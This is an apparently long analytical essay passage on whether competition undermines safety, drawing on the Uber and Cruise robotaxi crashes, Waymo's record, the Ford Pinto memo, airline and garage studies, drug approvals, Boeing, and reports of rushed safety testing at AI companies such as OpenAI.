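Uber had fitted its own sensors and software to a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car was traveling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road when Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision from the car's data.

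| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
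| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual behavior of that type of object, so it predicted that a vehicle would stay in its lane. But each time her classification changed, the software discarded her past positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers.

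The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking. The delay was meant to prevent violent braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded during that second. By the end of the delay, braking within the limit Uber had set could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to respond to that situation by sounding an alert and slowing the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

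The delay may have mattered less than the limits on braking. By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. But Uber had limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay.

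The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its system on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a dummy also gave good results.

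By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. So a safer arrangement had been possible with some engineering time.

### From two operators to one

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

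Uber could have predicted the operator's inattention. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. She had completed the same route 73 times. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make the recording easier. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or told the operator to put her phone away.

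Uber also had warnings before the crash. Supervisors rarely checked footage from the cars' interior cameras, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture, and these facts support that finding.

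Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. That would be a typical case of normalization, but The New York Times reported after the crash that staff had raised safety concerns about having only one operator. The Information later published an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, had sent to executives five days before Herzberg's death. In it, he warned that the cars were routinely in accidents and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

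No regulator had examined Uber's test plans. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed the company and the rules did not require an application. The federal government asked developers for safety reports but did not require them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held test permits in California alone.

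### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after its accident, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports.

A human-driven Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph as she crossed against the signal, threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane and drove off. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph. It had been speeding up slightly since the Nissan struck her, and its software began braking only a quarter of a second before impact. Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", though it thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

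The dragging was avoidable. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with the woman underneath. Exponent traced this to two errors. First, the sensors tracking objects for the collision-detection system picked up only her raised leg just before the impact, so the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was meant to pull over in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. Second, Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop even though the car was already in the outermost lane.

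The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped after about 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A camera on the left side had shown the woman's legs throughout. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

The next day Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which was some reason to think another such collision was unlikely, but was no evidence about what a car would do after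 hitting someone. Cruise kept running driverless taxis for another three weeks and recalled 950 cars in November to correct the collision software.

### What Cruise told the authorities

More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials on 3 October. The dragging appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as the "Biggest issue candidly". Cruise nevertheless decided to play a 45-second video of the accident and wait for questions. One audience was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

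| Audience | What they saw or received | Did anyone discuss the dragging on 3 October? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing, then a full copy within three hours | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A video, probably with interruptions, then a full copy ten days later | No |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video | Yes, after officials saw it and asked |
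| Reporters | A clip that ended before the dragging | No |

Cruise's press team went further, and kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, for hours after senior staff knew otherwise. When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October about the dragging, Cruise chose not to answer, to avoid another round of coverage.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, on 3 October, omitted the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after a crash. The paralegal who drafted it said he had not known about the dragging. A second report a week later also left it out. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, saying it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

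Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon, which would have been strange if Cruise were hiding the dragging. However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise, and that the company had offered $75,000 to settle a California case with a possible fine of up to $1.5 million. California eventually accepted $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and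 agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, at least for the written report. It does not prove what any one employee intended, because a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial. The criminal charge, like Boeing's, was for misleading a regulator and not for the design.

The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's other losses. SFist (2024) describes Vogt's resignation and major layoffs in November 2023, after the company had lost hope of regaining the trust of regulators and the public. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A manager considering only Cruise's commercial interests would have told the regulators everything on the first morning.

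### Evidence that Waymo was the reason

Uber's leaders felt competitive pressure. In 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, told Business Insider that self-driving cars were a matter of survival, because a rival with cheaper driverless taxis could put Uber out of business. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In messages that emerged from the case, Anthony Levandowski, who had left Google and come to lead Uber's self-driving project, described the project as a race that Uber had to win. But both men had lost those jobs by the summer of 2017, before Uber removed the second operator.

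Closer to the crash, the pressure seems to have come more from deadlines. The New York Times reported that Uber's self-driving division wanted to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to give the new chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April. It also reported that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 in California. The roads and counting rules differed, but the gap was large enough to show that Uber was far behind.

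There is less evidence about Cruise than about Uber. GM told investors in January 2023 that Cruise's goal was to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the condition for expanding. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, but those insiders were speaking after the accident. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent was asked to review Cruise's safety culture, so they had little reason to look for the effects of competition on its engineering.

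| Decision | Reason on record | Link to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: one operator per car | A simpler recording task and more test cars | Fairly strong inference, since more cars could speed up development |
| Uber: Volvo's braking off | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Weak inference, since solving the problem took time |
| Uber: one-second delay | False alarms | Weak inference, since a smoother ride would impress executives and customers |
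| Cruise: pulling over after a side collision | Getting out of traffic | No evidence |
| Cruise: keeping the fleet running | The cars' overall safety record | Plausible inference, since Cruise was trying to expand |
| Cruise: leaving the media story uncorrected | Avoiding more bad publicity | Weak inference, since staff wrote about the press and "enemies", not Waymo |

The decision to use one operator per car is the best candidate for an effect of competition because Uber connected it with running more cars, but the NTSB does not mention any rival as a reason. Uber was not copying Waymo's best-known step, since it began moving to one operator in September 2017 and Waymo did not announce until November that it had taken the human driver out of some of its cars near Phoenix.

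Dan Luu, a software engineer, offers a different explanation for Cruise's conduct after the accident. He argues that what Quinn Emanuel found unacceptable is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than what most of them do, but that it clashes with the expectations of industries where mistakes kill people. This explains why Cruise staff habitually treated bad news as a publicity problem, without relying on competition from Waymo as a cause. But Waymo grew out of Google, so a technology background alone cannot explain why its record differs from Cruise's.

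### Waymo's record

Waymo, then a Google project, learned about inattentive operators earlier and with less harm. In 2013 Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways under human supervision. Cameras recorded employees using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. Google gave up on a car that relied on its driver to take over and worked towards one that needed no driver. This approach took much longer to yield a product, and Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020.

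Waymo's published safety data are good. Its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo chose the method, but published it in a peer-reviewed journal. The miles were too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths, because about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States.

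Waymo has also had failures. Between February 2024 and December 2025 it issued four recalls, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains, and illegally passed stopped school buses. The school bus violations are the most worrying, because the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more of them after Waymo had updated its software. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact.

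By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Uber had sold its self-driving division in 2020 and was offering Waymo's cars to its own customers in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo, the most cautious of the three companies, had become the market leader. Competition therefore did not force every company to cut its safety margin, and the two that cut theirs did not benefit.

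Waymo had also started years before Uber and Cruise, and its parent company, Alphabet, had the money to wait. Like Airbus in 2011, Waymo was ahead, while Uber and Cruise, like Boeing, were trying to catch up. Being behind may be more dangerous than just having a rival, but three companies are too few to separate that effect from differences in management and money. Waymo's record is also no evidence of how its managers would behave if a competitor were about to overtake it.

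## Does competition make products less safe? Evidence beyond the famous cases

Three self-driving car companies are too few to show whether competition makes products less safe. Adding Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, NASA and BP helps less than it might seem to, since people study these organisations mainly because something went badly wrong. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, and it hides how often the same pressures do no harm.

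Most accidents could involve companies with competitors even if competition made products safer. Suppose 1,000 companies launch a hazardous product, and 800 of them are racing a rival. If 8 of those 800 have a fatal accident and 4 of the other 200 do, the risk is twice as high without a rival, but companies with a rival still have two-thirds of the accidents. Calculating these rates requires counting the companies that had no accident. NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage.

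Hindsight makes this worse, because nobody searches the files of a successful aircraft for warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### The Ford Pinto memo

In 1970 Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car meant to compete with cheap imports. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could break it open. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, who wrote about Ford's later criminal trial, critics accused the company of hurrying to produce a car weighing less than 2,000 pounds and costing less than $2,000, even though its own tests had revealed problems at the rear. The journalist Mark Dowie wrote in 1977 that Ford had allowed about 25 months for development instead of the usual 43. He argued that Ford was already making the factory's tools when crash tests exposed the weak tank, so a change would have been expensive.

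If Dowie was right, the Pinto is a good example of production pressure leading to a dangerous design. But much of the case's fame comes from an internal Ford memo that weighed the cost of preventing fires against the value of the lives that would be lost. The figures below come from Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
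| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Changes to cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Changes to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures, the changes would have cost nearly three times what they were worth. The result depends heavily on the value given to a life, and costs and benefits would have been equal at about $690,000 per death. Many people have taken the memo as proof that Ford decided to let Pinto drivers burn because an $11 repair was too expensive. If they are right, the memo would be about the clearest evidence yet found of a company acting as an amoral calculator.

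In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz concluded that Ford's Pinto memo was not about the decision it is famous for. Its heading refers to a federal test for fuel leaks in rollovers, but the Pinto fires followed rear-end collisions. Its calculation also covers 12.5 million vehicles, including trucks, while Ford recalled only 1.5 million Pintos in 1978. Ford's staff wrote the memo for regulators about three years after the Pinto went on sale, and they used the regulators' own estimate of $200,000 per death.

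People have kept repeating the story since it was corrected. A writer at WardsAuto, a trade publication, brought up exploding Pintos while discussing Toyota's sudden-acceleration problems, and a Ford manager responded by citing Schwartz's article. Federal investigators knew of 27 deaths from these explosions by the time of the recall, and Schwartz had also found that the explosions did not kill thousands of people.

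None of this shows that the Pinto was safe or that Ford's schedule did no harm. The accusation of haste may still be right, but it has to rest on evidence about the crash tests and the factory's tools. The documents on the 737 MAX are better evidence than the Pinto memo because they concern the aircraft that crashed and date from when Boeing was designing it.

### Airline profits and accidents

A study avoids selecting on the outcome if it also includes organisations that had no accident. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, because fatal accidents alone were too rare to analyse precisely, at about one per airline every six years.

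Rose tested whether airlines had more accidents in the year after a low operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue. Her model has this form:

expected accidents = flights × e^(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. She estimated b at about −0.97. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's margin (one standard deviation in her data) therefore multiplies its accident rate by e^(−0.97 × 0.076), or about 0.93. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant about 3.2 accidents per million flights instead of 3.4.

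The estimate is imprecise and just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. But it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the fewer accidents. The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest ones. She suggests that the FAA may have supervised the largest airlines more closely, or that they may have found it easier to pay for safety in a bad year.

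She found a similar pattern in reports of lesser incidents between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reports. Large airlines with higher profits also had more reports, which is hard to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its problems.

Low profit is also different from competition. Higher fuel prices can reduce an airline's profits even if it faces no new rival, and Boeing was making plenty of money while it was losing customers to Airbus.

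Managers may be most tempted to save on safety when they are close to a financial target. Peter Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, an accident became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profitability goal, in either direction. Airlines doing much worse than before were therefore among the safest, which one would not expect from Rose's results. Her model assumed that higher profit always affected safety in the same direction, so it could not have detected a peak in accidents at intermediate profits. Perhaps a small saving is worth making only when it would be enough to reach the target. Madsen did not think managers were consciously cutting safety spending to reach it.

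The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. American companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Financial targets are a form of production pressure, but a company can face them without having a strong rival.

### Accidents after airline deregulation

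If competition endangers passengers, flying in the United States should have become more dangerous after 1978, when Congress began removing government control of fares and routes. Rose explains in a separate review that some people feared the airlines' good safety record had depended on those controls. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the lawyer Paul Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety.

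The accident rate nevertheless kept falling. Rose's estimates imply a decline of about 7 per cent a year between 1957 and 1986, enough to halve the rate every decade, and she found no increase in risk after deregulation.

This is compatible with her finding about profits because that effect was small. A fall of 7.6 points in an airline's margin raised its expected accident rate by about as much as one year of general progress lowered it. Competition could have reduced profits across the industry and made each airline slightly less safe than it would otherwise have been, without reversing the overall decline in accident rates.

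The falling accident rate is good evidence that fierce competition does not have to make an industry more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that competition did no harm, because better aircraft and air traffic control were already making flying safer, and accidents might have fallen faster under the old rules. Rose also lacked the data to include commuter airlines, although she found the strongest link between profit and safety among small airlines. On the other hand, lower fares probably persuaded some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is more dangerous.

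Congress had also deregulated prices but not safety. The FAA kept certifying aircraft and inspecting airlines, so the new competitors all had to meet the same legal minimum. The result is therefore weak evidence about industries that have no such minimum or in which companies can choose their own inspectors.

### Garages that compete to be lenient

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at a private garage, which the driver chooses. Garages cannot compete on the price of the test because it is fixed, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A garage that does this may earn much more from repairs and servicing over the following years.

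In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests, conducted at more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted how many other facilities were within 0.2 miles of each one. Each additional neighbour was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Because only about 7 per cent of cars fail, that amounts to wrongly passing about 1 in every 100 cars that should fail.

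Garages may cluster where people look after their cars, which would raise pass rates without any leniency. Bennett and his colleagues still found the effect after accounting for each car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. They also found that facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so cannot lose customers to competitors, did not become more lenient when more testing facilities were nearby.

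An even better check compares cars on which cheating was easier with cars on which it was harder. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the computer's stored codes. Clearing them also resets several indicators that the computer needs time to restore. The rules allowed two of these indicators to be unset in cars made between 1996 and 2000, but only one in newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each additional neighbouring competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating.

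Garages that had opened within the past year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. These new garages had few regular customers, and 40 per cent of them stopped testing within a year. This fits the suspicion, raised by the Boeing, Uber and Cruise cases, that competitive pressure is most dangerous when a company is trying to catch up.

This is some of the best evidence that competition itself can corrupt a safety check, though it explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies had estimated that garages in several places fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed, so removing one nearby competitor would leave most of the fraud in place. Dirty exhaust also differs from a plane crash because it comes from many small decisions, none of which is likely to ruin the garage on its own.

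### Races to publish protein structures

Most of the engineers in the famous cases thought they were doing acceptable work, unlike the garages, which were breaking the law. Scientists who race to publish are more like those engineers. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually want to be the first to publish each shape. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a team that finishes second is nearly 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper receives 21 per cent fewer citations.

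Careful work takes longer, so each team has to weigh a better result against the risk that another team will publish first. Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most rivals and therefore the most hurried work. They could test this because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds objective measures of each structure's quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve. They estimated each protein's importance by using what scientists knew about it before the work began to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

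Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 per cent. Scientists finished the structures of the more important proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

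To test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to map many different structures, and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20 per cent of these groups' structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of everyone else's. If difficulty explained the poorer work on important proteins, these groups' quality should have fallen as much as everyone else's, but it fell less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

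So competition can lower the quality of work by capable, honest people, even when the loser still gets part of the reward. But the damage was mostly temporary, because other scientists later produced better structures of the same proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An aircraft manufacturer can also improve a hurried design later, but people will already have flown on the original.

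### Drug approvals before a deadline

Drug regulators have no competitors, so their deadlines let researchers study the effects of time pressure separately from those of competition. Since 1992, a law has given the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more money for reviewers but set time limits for their decisions. The FDA has six months to decide on the most valuable drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

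Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before these deadlines. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. The researchers suspected that reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss the risks and decide how to explain them to doctors.

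Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this result in *Time Enough for Safety*, reporting that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was not a neutral party, because he had been involved in an earlier dispute between FDA officials and Carpenter, but that does not make the data errors less important. Such studies also call for caution because reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, so these would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushed.

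Holidays are a better test because their timing has nothing to do with how difficult a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) puts December's share at about 20 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Cohen and his colleagues linked the drugs approved in these surges to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

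Reviewers could still have been choosing which drugs to finish before Christmas, so this evidence does not rule out other explanations, but it supports hurry as a cause more strongly than the study of legal deadlines does. A faster review may also save patients who would otherwise have died waiting for the drug, and a count of side effects does not include that benefit.

### Did Boeing have too little competition?

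Less competition can also lower quality, Khan (2024) argued in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, using Boeing as her example. She was then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. When Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, it became the only American manufacturer of large airliners. Khan argued that this allowed it to slow innovation and let quality decline, because "firms that face little competition have limited incentive to improve their products". She added that Boeing began to treat its skilled workers as a cost and may have become too big to fail.

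Khan pointed out that Boeing consistently spent less on research and development than Airbus. Complacency could explain that, but so could a shortage of engineers or a preference for paying shareholders. She also cited Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, but in the remark she quotes in a footnote, he describes how the merger changed Boeing's culture and does not mention a lack of rivals.

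The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied in *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"* that Khan had ignored decades of rivalry with Airbus. By 1997 Airbus had a third of the world market, up from 16 per cent ten years earlier. Boeing had 60 per cent, and its share kept falling. Four of the five commissioners who reviewed the merger had concluded that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a meaningful competitor in airliners. ITIF accepted that the merger might have damaged Boeing by replacing engineers with managers who cared more about costs.

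ITIF also blames competition for some of the concentration Khan complained about. Competition between the DC-10 and the TriStar weakened both manufacturers, and neither aircraft was a commercial success. Lockheed stopped making airliners in 1981, and McDonnell Douglas invested too little in new ones.

ITIF has the better explanation of the 737 MAX's design. A company without a serious rival would have had little reason to drop its plans for a new airliner within months of a phone call from one customer. Khan's theory also does not easily explain why Airbus, which sold aircraft in the same market and also had only one large competitor, did not have similar problems.

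But Khan has a point about what happened after the crashes. An airline that had lost confidence in Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. Airlines kept ordering the MAX after two crashes and the loss of a door plug. Boeing therefore faced strong pressure to match Airbus's fuel savings but much weaker pressure to protect its reputation for safety. A third manufacturer might have increased both kinds of pressure, and it is hard to say which would have mattered more.

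### What buyers can see

Competition usually improves products. Bennett and his colleagues cite studies in which companies with more rivals kept more goods in stock or delivered them on time more often. Customers notice these things and can go elsewhere. Competition should improve safety in the same way when buyers can judge it. Safety is most at risk when buyers can judge a product's other qualities but not how safe it is.

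The MAX fits this well. Boeing worked hard on its price, fuel use and training requirements, all of which airlines could compare with those of the A320neo. But Boeing had not told airlines that MCAS existed, so they could not take into account how many sensors it used. Similarly, someone buying a Pinto in 1970 could see that it was small and cheap but not how its fuel tank would behave in a collision.

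Accidents can reveal hidden dangers. ITIF says McDonnell Douglas's reputation never recovered after a 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago caused partly by faulty engineering. The risk of such damage gives every manufacturer a commercial reason to be careful. However, managers may discount that risk if they think an accident is unlikely or expect to have left the company before one happens, whereas they can measure the loss of an order the same week.

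Even when buyers can see a danger, competition won't necessarily reduce it if someone else will suffer from it. New York drivers can easily find out which garages are lenient about exhaust emissions, and competition makes the problem worse because drivers want leniency, while other people breathe the exhaust. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Arizona, was a pedestrian, not a customer. Passengers choosing between driverless taxis might care about their own safety and the fare, and much less about people crossing the road.

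Regulators can make up for some of this by setting a minimum standard that no competitor may undercut. That may be why the largest airlines in Rose's study showed no clear link between profit and accidents, and why deregulating fares did not lead to more crashes. Such a standard can fail, as it did with the garages, when the same law applies to every business but the state leaves enforcement to businesses that could lose customers by applying it. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA faced a milder version of this conflict.

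These conditions come from very different industries, and no study has tested them together. Publishing safety records can help buyers who lack information, but it works slowly when disasters are rare. Suppose one airline has a fatal accident every 5 million flights and another has one every 10 million. If each operates 500,000 flights a year, the first will have an accident about every 10 years and the second about every 20. A passenger comparing their records over the past five years would most likely see no fatal accidents at either.

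## Competitive pressure among AI developers: the record so far

Like airline passengers, people choosing between AI models have trouble judging safety. They can compare prices and answers in minutes, but they cannot see how long a company tested a model or what worried its testers. If competition harms safety mainly where buyers cannot judge it, then it is likely to harm safety in AI.

Most of the evidence concerns three rivals, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). In some cases a company has admitted that competition affected a decision. In others, employees have told journalists so, often anonymously. Claims that appear only in lawsuits are the weakest, because a complaint presents one side's case before anyone has tested it. Even an admission needs some care, because a company may blame competition to excuse its decision.

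### From ChatGPT to Leike's resignation

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it explained in an essay on AI safety that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. This is an admission that other companies' releases affected its timing. But Anthropic had held Claude back partly to avoid speeding up the field, and that reason weakened once a similar product was available.

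Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was adding a chatbot to its search engine. In April 2023 The New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if it is first sometimes by only a matter of weeks. The email is good evidence of competitive pressure because Schillace wrote it at the time and gave rivalry as the reason for haste, but it does not show that anyone cancelled a test as a result.

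Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company had promised this research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

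Leike's statement is more reliable than an anonymous quotation because he signed it and was in a position to know. But he blamed products, not a competitor, so he was describing production pressure. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, though he may have chosen it because he preferred its approach to safety.

Barkett and colleagues count such departures as evidence that safety concerns do not reach the people who decide on releases. But the departures are better evidence of disagreement than of poor communication, because Leike had been arguing with OpenAI's leaders for some time. The silence of most former employees also shows little, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

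### One week to test GPT-4o

Leike published his statement four days after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images. The launch was on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet a model's launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team confirmed that the work had taken about a week, and said this was enough time to complete the tests but not the best way to do them. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

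The short testing period is therefore close to an admitted fact, but the connection with Google comes from insiders. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to draw attention away from Google's conference and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days with no time to check their results. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. In its published safety report, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, which was low enough for release.

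In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Seven more lawsuits, filed in California that November, also accuse OpenAI of compressing months of testing into a week to get ahead of Google.

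In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI denied causing the boy's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The claim that Altman overruled his staff goes beyond what employees had told the newspapers, so it depends on internal messages or testimony.

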